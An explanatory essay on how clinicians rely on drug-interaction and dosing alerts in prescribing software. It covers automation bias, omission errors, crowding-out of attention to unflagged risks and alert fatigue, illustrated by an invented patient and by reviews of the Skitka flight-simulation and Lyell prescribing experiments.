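# Clinical alerts, automation bias and attention to risks the system does not flag

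## Prescribing alerts, and the ways clinicians can rely on them

Clinical decision support is software that checks a patient's data and gives the clinician advice, a warning or a mark on an image. In *Clinical decision support systems*, Beeler, Bates and Hug (2014) describe it as a link between patient data and an electronic knowledge base. Many clinicians see it when they prescribe, as an alert about a drug interaction, an allergy or a dose. In *Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry Systems*, Kuperman, Bobb and colleagues (2007) say that prescribing is complex and error-prone, and that such software can make it safer and cheaper.

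Alert systems do not check for every danger, however, and they miss some of the dangers they do check for. Clinicians who work with alerts may look less carefully for dangers that the system does not flag. This could happen in two ways, which researchers often treat as one. A clinician may take the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, or an alert about one danger may draw the clinician's attention away from another.

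### From order to override

Mrs. Hale, an invented patient, is 76 and takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Her kidneys filter at less than a quarter of the healthy rate. She arrives in hospital with an infection and nerve pain, and her doctor, Dr. Reyes, orders the antibiotic metronidazole and 900 mg of gabapentin three times a day. Metronidazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, which raises the risk of bleeding. Gabapentin leaves the body through the kidneys, so although 2,700 mg a day is within the usual limit for a healthy adult, it will build up in Mrs. Hale and may leave her sedated and confused. The hospital's software has a rule about warfarin with metronidazole but none that relates gabapentin to kidney function.

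Dr. Reyes types both orders into the hospital's order-entry program, which sends them to be checked. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes a design in which the program calls a separate checking service, which runs a rule engine and returns any alerts to the doctor's screen. An interaction check compares the new drug with the patient's current drugs; the Boston primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* used about 5,000 interaction rules. To check a dose, the system in *OntoPharma* calculates the total daily dose from the size and frequency of each dose, adding together tablets and injections of the same ingredient where one limit covers every route. For patients with kidney failure, it also looks up the most recent filtration result. Other systems replace the written rules with a model that is trained on past patients and estimates a risk.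 Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) give sepsis prediction as an example in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

A threshold determines which matches reach the clinician as alerts. The primary care system in *Optimization and impact of an evidence-based pre-audit prescription decision system* sorts its findings into eight levels. Physicians never see levels 1 to 4. Level 5 is advisory, level 6 requires the physician to confirm, level 7 requires a correction, and level 8 blocks the prescription. The kidney transplant system in *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* opens a pop-up only when a drug is contraindicated or its dose needs changing, because its patients take so many drugs that a pop-up for every rule would overwhelm their doctors.

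The warfarin interaction exceeds the alert threshold, so an alert appears. Dr. Reyes can accept it, by cancelling or changing the order, or override it. Some systems prompt for a reason before an override, and the one studied in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* prompts for a password. An override may be sound. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists common reasons for overriding, including that the doctor will monitor the patient or that the patient has tolerated the combination before. Dr. Reyes could keep the metronidazole and order frequent clotting tests. If he instead accepts the alert and chooses another antibiotic, the alert has worked as intended, but the gabapentin order still goes through unchanged.

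### Four outcomes, and a risk outside them

For any problem that a system checks, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Real problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Correct alert: warfarin with metronidazole | False alert: a penicillin allergy that Mrs. Hale does not have |
| No alert | Missed risk: an interaction with a drug that her medication list omits | Correct silence: a blood pressure tablet at a safe dose |

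How much reassurance a clinician can reasonably take from the absence of an alert depends on the system's sensitivity (the share of real problems it detects), its specificity (the share of problem-free cases it correctly passes), and how common the problem is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 orders contain a dangerous interaction, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. The system flags 45 of the dangerous orders and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 860 orders with no alert, 5 are dangerous. The chance of a dangerous interaction is therefore about 0.6 percent when there is no alert, compared with 5 percent across all orders, so some trust in the absence of an alert is justified.

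The software at Mrs. Hale's hospital never compares her gabapentin dose with her kidney function, so the overdose is an unscreened risk and the arithmetic in the table does not apply to it. If 5 percent of orders carry a kidney-related dosing error and nothing checks for it, the chance of such an error is still 5 percent when no alert appears, even if the interaction checker is perfect.

Whether a danger is missed or unscreened depends on which system the hospital has installed. Eppenga, Derijks and colleagues (2011) ran the same 4,023 hospital medication orders through two systems, only one of which used patient characteristics and laboratory results (*Comparison of a basic and an advanced pharmacotherapy-related clinical decision support system*). A system without laboratory results cannot screen for Mrs. Hale's problem. One that has them could still miss it, for instance if her last kidney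 test predates her decline. A real problem that falls below the display threshold also counts as missed, because the system checked for it but did not alert the clinician.

It can be hard to tell which risks a system doesn't check, because the screen looks the same when there is no risk, when the system misses one and when it doesn't check for one. *OntoPharma*'s dose, interaction and kidney checks all skip drugs prescribed "as needed", so the same drug at the same strength may be checked on one order and not on the next. The first version of the Chinese rule set covered 150 drugs. According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, the first stage of the US federal certification standards required checks for drug interactions and drug allergies, so doctors there could rely on having those two checks but not necessarily others.

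### Automation bias, complacency and verification

Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), traces the term automation bias to a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues of students in a simulated flight task. The researchers defined it as the use of automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The person uses the system's output as a mental shortcut, or heuristic, instead of searching for information and weighing it themselves.

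Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not signal it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* gives the example of a missing warning about an excessive dose, which is close to Mrs. Hale's case. Her case is an omission error only if the missing signal caused the mistake. If Dr. Reyes did not know that gabapentin needs a lower dose in kidney failure, he would have made the same mistake on paper. A commission error is acting on a system's advice or flag when it is wrong, as Dr. Reyes would if he withheld a safe penicillin because of the false allergy alert.

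Complacency, a related idea, usually means monitoring an automated system too little, though usage varies. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), say it occurs when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation when people make errors with computer help, but the real cause may be a more complex process of deciding under uncertainty. That is a good reason to use the term sparingly, since a writer who uses it may be presenting a guess about someone's state of mind as a description of what they did.

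Goddard also reports a distinction from Dixon's work that is easier to observe. Reliance means following the automation when it indicates that all is well, and compliance means following it when it indicates that action is needed. A person can show a lot of one and little of the other.

Verification means checking a prescription or a flag against an independent source, such as a drug reference. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which medical students used a simulated prescribing system. Alerts linked to the reference entry for the drug, and participants could also open the reference from the medication chart and the order screen. Where doctors open the reference can affect which drugs they check. If Dr. Reyes clicks through from the warfarin alert and reads about metronidazole, he has conscientiously verified the flag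 but still has not looked up gabapentin.

### Why alert fatigue is a different failure

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts after they have received many irrelevant ones. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes users who receive so many alerts that they begin to ignore critical ones as well as trivial ones. This differs from an omission error, in which a clinician misses a problem because they take the absence of an alert as too strong a sign of safety.

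The same clinician can easily dismiss alerts and still depend on them to catch problems. By noon Dr. Reyes has closed thirty pop-ups, most of them pointless, and he closes the next one unread, although it concerns a serious drug interaction. An hour later he signs a gabapentin order for another patient, Mrs. Hale, without opening the drug reference, because no alert appeared.

Hospitals need different data to track each failure. Override logs record how often clinicians dismiss alerts, so they don't include the gabapentin order, which triggered no alert. The remedies can also conflict. Raising the display threshold spares clinicians many useless interruptions, but it also hides some real findings. This does the most harm where clinicians are most inclined to take the absence of an alert as a sign that an order is safe.

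### Three questions and the comparisons that answer them

The first question is whether clinicians check prescriptions less carefully when a system shows no alert. To answer it, researchers need to show the same faulty prescription to two comparable groups of clinicians, one using a system that gives no alert and one with no system. If more clinicians miss the gabapentin dose with the system than without it, they are relying on the absence of an alert. Challen and colleagues note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine's advice is that a case is normal. The absence of a prescribing alert is a weaker signal, since it is not an assessment of the patient.

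A flag on one risk might crowd out detection of another in the same patient. Testing this requires a different comparison, in which both groups have the system and see Mrs. Hale's chart with the gabapentin error unflagged, but only one group gets the warfarin alert. The alert might make the doctor less likely to catch the gabapentin error by using up his time and attention, or more likely to catch it by sending him to the drug reference and making him more careful with the whole chart.

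A single experiment with three groups can separate the two effects. Write *m*(none) for the share of clinicians who miss the gabapentin error with no system, *m*(silent) for the share who miss it with a system that gives no alert, and *m*(flag) for the share who miss it when the system flags the warfarin interaction. Then:

- reliance on silence = *m*(silent) − *m*(none)
- crowding-out = *m*(flag) − *m*(silent)

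A study that compares only *m*(flag) with *m*(none) measures the combined effect and cannot separate its parts. The experiment by Lyell and colleagues has this limitation. In their faulty-software condition, the system gave no alert for the planted prescribing error and gave a false alert about a safe medicine in the same scenario. Any extra misses could be due to trust in the absence of an alert, distraction by the false alert, or both. Participants were also not told which types of error the system checked for, so they could not have known whether it had missed a risk or did not screen for it.

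The remaining question is whether an alert for one patient makes clinicians less careful with others. For example, Dr. Reyes might miss an unflagged dosing error in Mr. Ortiz's chart more often on days when Mrs. Hale's chart produces an alert. A study could test this by using two versions of a whole ward list or clinic session, one with alerts on some patients and one with none, and comparing how often clinicians detect errors in the patients who have no alert in either version. Comparing flagged with unflagged patients in hospital records would be misleading, because flagged patients are usually sicker and take more drugs.

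Studies need a comparison without the system because people miss many errors unaided. In the scenarios that Lyell and colleagues ran with no decision support, participants missed the planted error 49 percent of the time. Without that comparison, readers might blame the software for every error missed while it was running. Participants also need to know when no checking is in operation, because a screen with no alerts could otherwise reassure them just as a working system would. Lyell and colleagues told them this and advised them to use the drug reference.

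Some studies use each clinician as their own control, recording their answer before and after they see the computer's advice. This design detects commission errors well, because a correct answer that becomes wrong after bad advice was probably changed by that advice. It is a poor test of whether clinicians rely on the absence of an alert, because they have already searched the case unaided before the system gives any output.

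### How the subject came into medicine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the first descriptions of automation bias to aviation research, with clinical examples coming later. Early clinical evidence was often a by-product of other research. In 1999 Friedman and colleagues tested two diagnostic programs and found that doctors gained a correct diagnosis after using them in 12 percent of cases and dropped one in 6 percent. The headline result, a net gain of 6 percent, combined the improvements with the new errors.

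*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011, often cited by its 2012 print date) is a systematic review of this scattered research. It included 74 of the 13,821 papers retrieved. According to Goddard's thesis, which reports the review at greater length, roughly 30 of these came from healthcare and slightly fewer from aviation. Fourteen of the healthcare papers were about computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious regions on medical images. The review covered how often automation bias occurs, what influences it (such as trust, confidence, experience, workload and time pressure) and what might reduce it, such as training, accountability and changes to how advice appears on screen.

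Four of the healthcare studies compared erroneous computer output with a control group and were similar enough to pool. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 54 percent of cases with the faulty output (231 of 427) and 42 percent without it (172 of 407). The pooled relative risk was 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Three studies concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms. The fourth is less comparable to the others because it looked at nurses checking computer-generated and handwritten orders for drug infusions. In four other studies, with before-and-after designs, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases.

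These figures show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians. But Goddard classed the errors in the pooled analysis as commission errors, and the systems displayed text that did not interrupt anyone. The result is therefore little evidence of how a doctor acts after receiving a correct pop-up about one drug and no signal about another. As late as 2017, Lyell and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet assessed the risk of automation bias in electronic prescribing.

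## Why a flag might change attention to risks that are not flagged

Psychologists have several explanations for why people check less when no alert appears, and for why a flag can draw attention away from risks that are not flagged. There are also reasons to expect a flag to make people search better. These explanations are hard to judge without a standard for how much searching is sensible, because a doctor who checks less when there is no alert may be using their time well.

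### How much reassurance silence justifies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the earlier arithmetic about silence into a general form. With *p* for how common the problem is, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity:

P(risk | no alert) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

The numerator is the share of all orders that carry the problem and are not flagged. The denominator adds the share that are safe and not flagged. Suppose *p* is 5 percent, *s* is 80 percent and *c* is 90 percent. Of 1,000 orders, 50 carry the problem, and the system flags 40 of them and misses 10. It also passes 855 of the 950 safe orders. So 10 of the 865 orders with no alert, or about 1.2 percent, carry the problem.

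If Dr. Reyes checked every order by hand and caught every error, he would find one error for every 20 orders without the system. With the system, he would find one for about every 87 unflagged orders. He can reasonably spend less time on unflagged orders if he has other uses for the time. How much less depends on the potential harm, since checking 87 orders may be worthwhile to prevent a fatal bleed but not a mild rash.

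None of this applies to a risk the software doesn't screen for, such as Mrs. Hale's gabapentin dose. The software never flags the problem (*s* = 0) and never raises a false alarm about it (*c* = 1), so the formula gives *p*, which is 5 percent here. Alerts about other matters don't change this if they appear on the same fraction *a* of orders with and without a kidney error, because then *s* = *a*, *c* = 1 − *a*, and *a* cancels out. Dr. Reyes would still find one error in every 20 orders he checked, so he has no reason to check fewer when no alert appears.

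A doctor who doesn't know whether the software checks for a risk should find the absence of an alert somewhat reassuring, but less so than if he knew it did. Suppose Dr. Reyes thinks the software is equally likely to have a kidney rule of the quality described above or no kidney rule at all. If no alert appears, he should put the chance of an error at about 3.2 percent. If there is in fact no rule, the chance is still 5 percent, and he would search less than that risk warrants. He would be reasoning soundly from wrong information about the software. Some apparent automation bias could have this cause, and giving doctors a list of what the system checks would do more to correct it than urging them to be vigilant.

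Clinicians' experience may not correct the mistake either. They see a false alert at once, but a problem the system missed may emerge days later on another ward, or never. They could easily judge the system's specificity accurately but greatly overestimate its sensitivity.

### Attention moves away from what the system watches

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* holds that manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If they do, a task that a reliable system already monitors is an obvious one to neglect. Dr. Reyes, for example, might neglect to check doses while he takes a phone call or sees the next patient. If this account is right, he should miss more dosing errors when he is busy and when the system has a good record. He should also miss them on days with no alerts, because the system's presence would be enough to shift his attention.

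The prediction becomes more exact if we distinguish complying with alerts from relying on their absence. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* treats these as two separate responses to a warning system. A sensible user would decide how far to comply with alerts by how often they are right, and how far to rely on their absence by how often there is no hazard when the system gives no alert.

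Those two figures can be far apart. In the example above, the system is right in 40 of its 135 alerts, or 30 percent, and in 855 of the 865 cases it doesn't flag, or nearly 99 percent. On these numbers, a doctor has some justification for dismissing most alerts and for trusting the absence of one. But that trust becomes a problem if the doctor extends it to risks that the software doesn't screen for.

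In practice, the two responses influence each other. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley asked whether false alarms are worse than misses in the subtitle of their 2006 technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In experiments they published the following year, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, whereas misses lowered only reliance. If prescribing works the same way, a system with many false alerts might make doctors less willing to assume that a prescription is safe when no alert appears, and so more likely to check for themselves. This benefit may not materialise, because a false penicillin alert shows Dr. Reyes that the allergy list is out of date, which has little bearing on whether the software catches excessive doses.

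Eye tracking can show shifts of attention directly. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded where people looked as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground and monitored the aircraft's condition. One group had no automated monitor and another had a perfect one. The other two had monitors that were 60 percent reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. Unlike error counts alone, this design can show whether people who don't trust the monitor to alert them to every problem look at the raw readings more often, and what they stop looking at to do so.

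### A flight simulation with a silent aid

The best-known test of whether people rely on the absence of an alert is the 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in detail what is evidently the same study. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events, or about one every 40 seconds.

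Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It was right about 88 events, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. The other half flew with the gauges and map alone.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
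| Missed, of the 6 events with no prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Followed, of the 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct, of the 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Both groups saw identical events with no prompt, so the difference of 38 percentage points directly measures reliance on the absence of a prompt. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65 percent accuracy on these events, but the mean she reports works out to 59 percent.) The result is hard to attribute to general inattention, since the students without the aid noticed nearly everything.

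However, the unaided group's low miss rate may partly reflect lenient scoring. On the six critical events, any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong one. On the ordinary events, where only a correct response counted, the same students failed 18 percent of the time. A gauge in a red zone is also plain to see, whereas a doctor has to know or look up how gabapentin leaves the body. Without software, participants in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues missed about half of the planted errors, which left less room for software to increase the miss rate. The 38-point gap shows that people can rely heavily on the absence of an alert, but the gap on a hospital ward would probably be smaller.

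The aid also improved overall performance by five events in 100. If every event mattered equally, the students were better off with it, despite the new errors. The balance would change if the events the aid missed were the dangerous ones.

Frequent failures may have made the students warier than most users of a good system. They encountered 12 failures in just over an hour, and on average they estimated that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues instead studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance, which is closer to the situation of a doctor whose software has caught every serious drug interaction for a year. They also treated wrong advice and missing advice as separate errors.

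All six unprompted events were of types that the aid normally announced, so they are missed risks in this report's terms. The experiment did not include a gauge that the aid never monitored, so it does not show whether people also relax about unscreened risks. It also did not test whether a prompt about one gauge made students overlook another.

### Why people trust the silence

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a press account of the published study, lists the researchers' explanations. People prefer the course that takes the least mental effort. They also work less hard in a group than alone (social loafing) and feel less responsible for a shared job. Both effects may apply when the other member of the group is a computer. People may also defer to the computer as an authority.

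Students' answers to a questionnaire give some support to the idea of shared responsibility. Those who felt that they could hand responsibility to the aid tended to have missed more events (a correlation of 0.44), as did those who believed that it made them more accurate. But because they answered after the flights, some may have been explaining their own lapses. Students who thought that the aid often gave wrong instructions tended to have missed fewer events, as one would expect, though Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship.

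A follow-up experiment in the same report compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone, all using the aid. The pairs missed as many unprompted events as the individuals did. Skitka also varied the training and, for half the participants, added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages. Students who learned about both types of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Neither the lesson nor the label, which could not appear when the aid gave no message, reduced the number of unprompted events students missed.

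A single lesson changed compliance but not reliance, which is good evidence for Meyer's distinction between them. The result also suggests why silence is a harder problem than a doubtful instruction. Silence gives people nothing specific to check, so they have to decide for themselves when and where to look.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, users follow a system's cues, or the absence of cues, without consulting evidence they could easily check. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. If Dr. Reyes never opens Mrs. Hale's kidney results, he shows the weak form. Putting the results beside the order might help him, but it would not help a doctor who has read them and assumes that the software would have flagged the dose if it were too high.

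Asking clinicians how they use alerts is unlikely to show whether a flag changes their attention to other risks, because their answers may not match their behavior. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

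### How a flag could draw attention away

The explanations so far predict problems when no alert appears. An alert that does appear might also cause problems, by directing attention to one place at the expense of others. In a 1999 experiment outside medicine, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull asked participants to search terrain for hidden targets, using a helmet-mounted or hand-held display that could point to a target's location. This cueing helped participants find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

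Missing an uncued target in a landscape when another target is cued resembles missing a gabapentin overdose listed below a warfarin alert, but it does not establish that the cue crowded out attention to the uncued target. People may miss that target because the cue drew their gaze, or because they assume that anything important would have a cue. Separating these explanations would require a comparison group that has the same system but sees no cue. The analogy with prescribing is also loose. A cue in a landscape moves the eyes, and its effect should be greatest on targets far from the cue. A drug chart is a short list, and Dr. Reyes may look straight at the gabapentin line without asking whether the dose suits the patient's kidney function.

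Radiologists have a different explanation for such errors, called satisfaction of search. A person who has found one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss another. The original idea was that the first find satisfies the searcher, who then stops looking too soon. For prescribing, this suggests that Dr. Reyes might deal with the warfarin interaction and feel that he has finished with Mrs. Hale's chart.

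Cueing and satisfaction of search predict different effects from false flags. A cue attracts the eye whether or not it is correct, so a false flag could still draw attention away from other risks. Satisfaction of search should not have this effect once the doctor sees that the flag is false, because he has found nothing to feel satisfied about. It should, however, occur when he spots an interaction without the software's help. An experiment that included such a discovery could therefore show how much of any loss of attention to other risks is due to the system and how much would follow any discovery.

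A shortage of time could cause the same errors without any bias. If Dr. Reyes has two minutes for Mrs. Hale's orders and spends 90 seconds on the warfarin alert, he has 30 seconds left for everything else. A false alert would do as much damage as a correct one if it took as long to resolve, and could do more if he had to search old notes to establish that it was false. If time is the whole explanation, the effect should disappear when people have unlimited time. An experiment without time limits might therefore find that alerts don't draw attention away from other risks, but that result would be little evidence about a busy ward.

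The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and most of it concerns people following advice, not overlooking what the advice leaves out. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate they could see. Half of the estimates in each round had a time limit. In about 7 percent of cases, experts who had been correct alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This was no more frequent under the time limit, but the experts relied on the AI more and their resulting errors were larger. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely on it less.

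### Why a flag could also help

Software that checks for drug interactions could give a doctor more time to look for risks it does not check. Dr. Reyes might stop looking up drug pairs and look up dose adjustments for kidney function instead. This would be an efficient division of labour if he knew what the software covered. He would catch more of the risks it does not screen for, but fewer of the interactions it should have flagged and missed.

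The flight simulation offers some evidence against this hope. The students with the aid did not keep their symbol on target any better than the others, and found the session just as difficult. Skitka concluded that the aid had not freed enough mental capacity to improve their tracking. But a few seconds saved on a gauge may not help with a continuous task like steering with a joystick, while a doctor can more easily use a saved minute.

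An alert might also make a clinician more careful. After nearly giving Mrs. Hale a dangerous combination, Dr. Reyes may distrust his other decisions about her and reread her whole chart. A correct alert should have a stronger effect than a false one because it shows him a real mistake he made, and the effect should fade if alerts become routine. Training did not reduce omission errors in the flight simulation, which casts some doubt on this effect because it suggests that people can know about the danger and still not look. However, a vivid reminder during a case may work better than a lesson beforehand.

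An alert may also be evidence of other risks, since flagged patients tend to be sicker and to take more drugs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a drug interaction alert, and 18 of them (9 percent) also have a kidney-related dosing error, compared with 32 of the other 800 (4 percent). In that case, a doctor who searches more widely after an alert is responding correctly.

The absence of an alert can therefore provide a little information even about a risk the system doesn't screen for. The probability stays at exactly 5 percent only if the risk is unrelated to whatever triggers the alerts. In this example, it falls to 4 percent when no alert appears, still far above the 1.2 percent that applies when the system screens for the problem. A doctor who can already see that Mrs. Hale is 76 and takes many drugs learns even less from whether an alert appears.

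### What each account predicts

In the table, "more" and "fewer" refer to how often people miss an unflagged problem. In the two columns with no flag on the screen, the comparison is with people who have no system. In the two columns with a flag elsewhere, it is with people whose system shows no flags.

| Account | Missed risk, no flag on screen | Correct flag elsewhere | False flag elsewhere | Unscreened risk, no flag on screen |
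|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational user who knows what the system checks | More, if the saved time is worth it | Fewer if flagged patients are sicker; otherwise no change | No change | Little or no change |
| Attention moves to other tasks | More, especially when busy | No change | Fewer, if the false flag lowers trust | More, if the user assumes that the system checks for it |
| Reliance as a separate response from compliance | More, where silence has usually been right | No change | No change if the two are independent; fewer if false alarms weaken both | More, if the user assumes that the system checks for it |
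| Cueing | No change | More, especially far from the flag | More, especially far from the flag | No change |
| Satisfaction of search | No change | More | No change, if the user rejects the flag | No change |
| Shortage of time | No change | More, unless time is unlimited | More, in line with the time it takes to resolve | No change |
| Freed time | More, because the time comes from checking these | No change | No change | Fewer |
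| Added caution | No change | Fewer | Fewer, until false flags become routine | No change |

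## Experiments with simulated prescribing alerts

Prescribing is convenient for testing these accounts because a researcher can plant an error in a list of medicines, decide whether the software flags it, and record whether the prescriber catches it. Lyell and colleagues did this with 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia. They wanted to know how much worse students did with incorrect software than with no software, and whether complicated cases or interruptions increased the difference.

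### Nine patients with one error each

Each student prescribed for nine hypothetical patients, working from a short history and a list of medicines to order. Hospital doctors and pharmacists advised on the cases, which resembled the work of a junior doctor admitting a patient. Each list included one medicine that was too dangerous to prescribe for that patient, and the others were safe. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

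The software was off for three of the patients, and the students knew it. For another three it worked correctly, showing an alert only when the student ordered the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false one for a safe medicine. Students could respond to an alert by removing the medicine or by typing a reason to keep it. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

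In each set of three patients, one had a short list of three medicines, one had a short list and came with an interruption, and one had eight medicines and a longer history. The interruption was a dose calculation that appeared while the student was reading about a drug. Random allocation of cases to conditions prevented the hardest cases from all being paired with the faulty software.

| | Software off | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
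|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% (159 of 324) | 8.3% (28 of 338) | 77.8% (277 of 356) |
| Withheld the safe comparison medicine | 7.4% (24 of 324) | 5.3% (18 of 338) | 64.3% (229 of 356) |

Correct alerts cut the share of errors that students missed from about one in two to one in twelve. The 28 missed errors that remained were overrides, in which students saw a correct alert and prescribed the medicine anyway. The students commonly explained that the patient needed treatment for the condition or was already taking the drug.

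The share of errors that students missed was 28.7 percentage points higher with faulty alerts than with no software. The increase was 33 points for short lists, 25 for short lists with an interruption and 27 for long lists, and all three increases are unlikely to be due to chance. Students also withheld a safe medicine after nearly two-thirds of the false alerts.

The increase may have differed between types of error. Students missed 28 drug interactions with the software off and 60 with faulty alerts, but missed dose errors rose only from 55 to 72. The faulty condition included about a tenth more cases, too few to explain the rise in missed interactions. Perhaps students associate alerts with interactions, so they trust the absence of an alert more when checking for interactions than for dose errors. Or they may have missed so many dose errors without the software that faulty alerts could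 add few more. Lyell and colleagues did not test this difference, but it matters for a patient like Mrs. Hale, whose gabapentin order is a dose error.

Neither complexity nor interruptions changed the rate of automation bias. With faulty alerts, students missed the error in 79 percent of both short and interrupted lists, and in 75 percent of long ones. These results are weak evidence that workload does not matter, because long lists were barely harder than short ones when the software was off (48 percent missed, compared with 46 percent). The experiment may not have varied difficulty enough to show an effect.

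The interruptions were also mild. The half-finished order stayed on screen, and students could take as long as they liked to resume it. The interruption appeared only when a student was reading drug information, so some students never triggered it, and the analysis excluded them. This removed 36 of the 120 interrupted cases with the software off but only 4 of the 120 with faulty alerts, so the two groups may not have been equally careful. The theory that attention moves to competing tasks predicts more misses when people are busy, but these students were never busy in the way Dr. Reyes is when he prescribes with a phone ringing.

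### What the false alert hides

The main weakness of the experiment is that the faulty software both missed the real error and raised a false alert, so the 28.7 points combine the effect of relying on the absence of an alert with the effect of a false alert drawing attention away from the real error.

Nothing else in the data separates reliance on silence from crowding-out, because the software was designed to give one alert for every patient whenever it was on. Students never saw a working system check the whole list and give no alert. The published figures are compatible with students missing, for example, 69 percent or 84 percent of errors in that situation. At 69 percent, reliance on silence would account for about 20 points and crowding-out for about 9. At 84 percent, reliance would account for 35 points, and the false alert would have helped by making students more careful.

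Every simulated patient had exactly one dangerous medicine, which could have added to crowding-out. A student who noticed this pattern after four or five patients could have mistaken a false alert for the one problem on the list and stopped looking. Dr. Reyes has no such reason to stop, since a real patient may have several errors or none.

A factorial design, which varies two or more things independently, could separate the effects. Every participant would see charts like Mrs. Hale's, each with a dangerous warfarin interaction, a safe penicillin order and a gabapentin overdose that never triggers an alert. The researchers would vary only the warfarin and penicillin alerts and add a condition with the software off.

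| Condition | Alert on the warfarin interaction | Alert on the safe penicillin | Share who miss the gabapentin overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software off | No | No | *m*(none) |
| Software on, silent | No | No | *m*(silent) |
| Correct alert only | Yes | No | *m*(correct) |
| False alert only | No | Yes | *m*(false) |
| Both alerts | Yes | Yes | *m*(both) |

Reliance on silence is still measured as *m*(silent) − *m*(none), but crowding-out is now measured separately for a correct alert, as *m*(correct) − *m*(silent), and for a false one, as *m*(false) − *m*(silent). The last row shows whether two alerts together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

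Lyell and colleagues included the software-off and false-alert conditions, but with only one real error per patient. No student therefore saw a correct alert beside a second, unflagged error, which is the situation that most concerns a hospital with good software.

Two additions would make the design more informative. Telling half the participants that the software has no rule for kidney function would show whether people still relax about a risk they know it doesn't screen for. Including some charts with no errors and others with several would prevent participants from learning when to stop looking. These additions would require a much larger sample. Lyell and colleagues calculated that they needed 120 students to detect a difference of 25 points. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 10 points would take about six times as many.

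A simpler step would be to reanalyse the existing data by the order in which the medicines appeared, which would require no new participants. The researchers randomised the positions of the dangerous medicine and the falsely flagged one. If the false alert drew attention away from the dangerous medicine, students should have missed more errors when the alert came first. If they instead took the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, the order should have made no difference. The comparison would be imperfect because students could return to earlier items in the list.

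### What the students looked up

The prescribing program logged each time a student opened the drug reference and how long the page stayed open. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used these logs to study how students checked their orders. Excluding interrupted cases, students opened the reference at least once in 65 percent of cases. Thirty-four students used it for every patient, and 11 never used it.

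When students opened the reference, they spent an estimated 34 percent of their time in it with the software off, 18.2 percent with correct alerts and 26.6 percent with faulty ones. Some of this decline is sensible, because an alert that correctly explains a danger leaves less to look up, and dealing with a pop-up adds to the total time. The decline with faulty alerts is more worrying, because the software had not flagged the dangerous medicine, which still needed checking.

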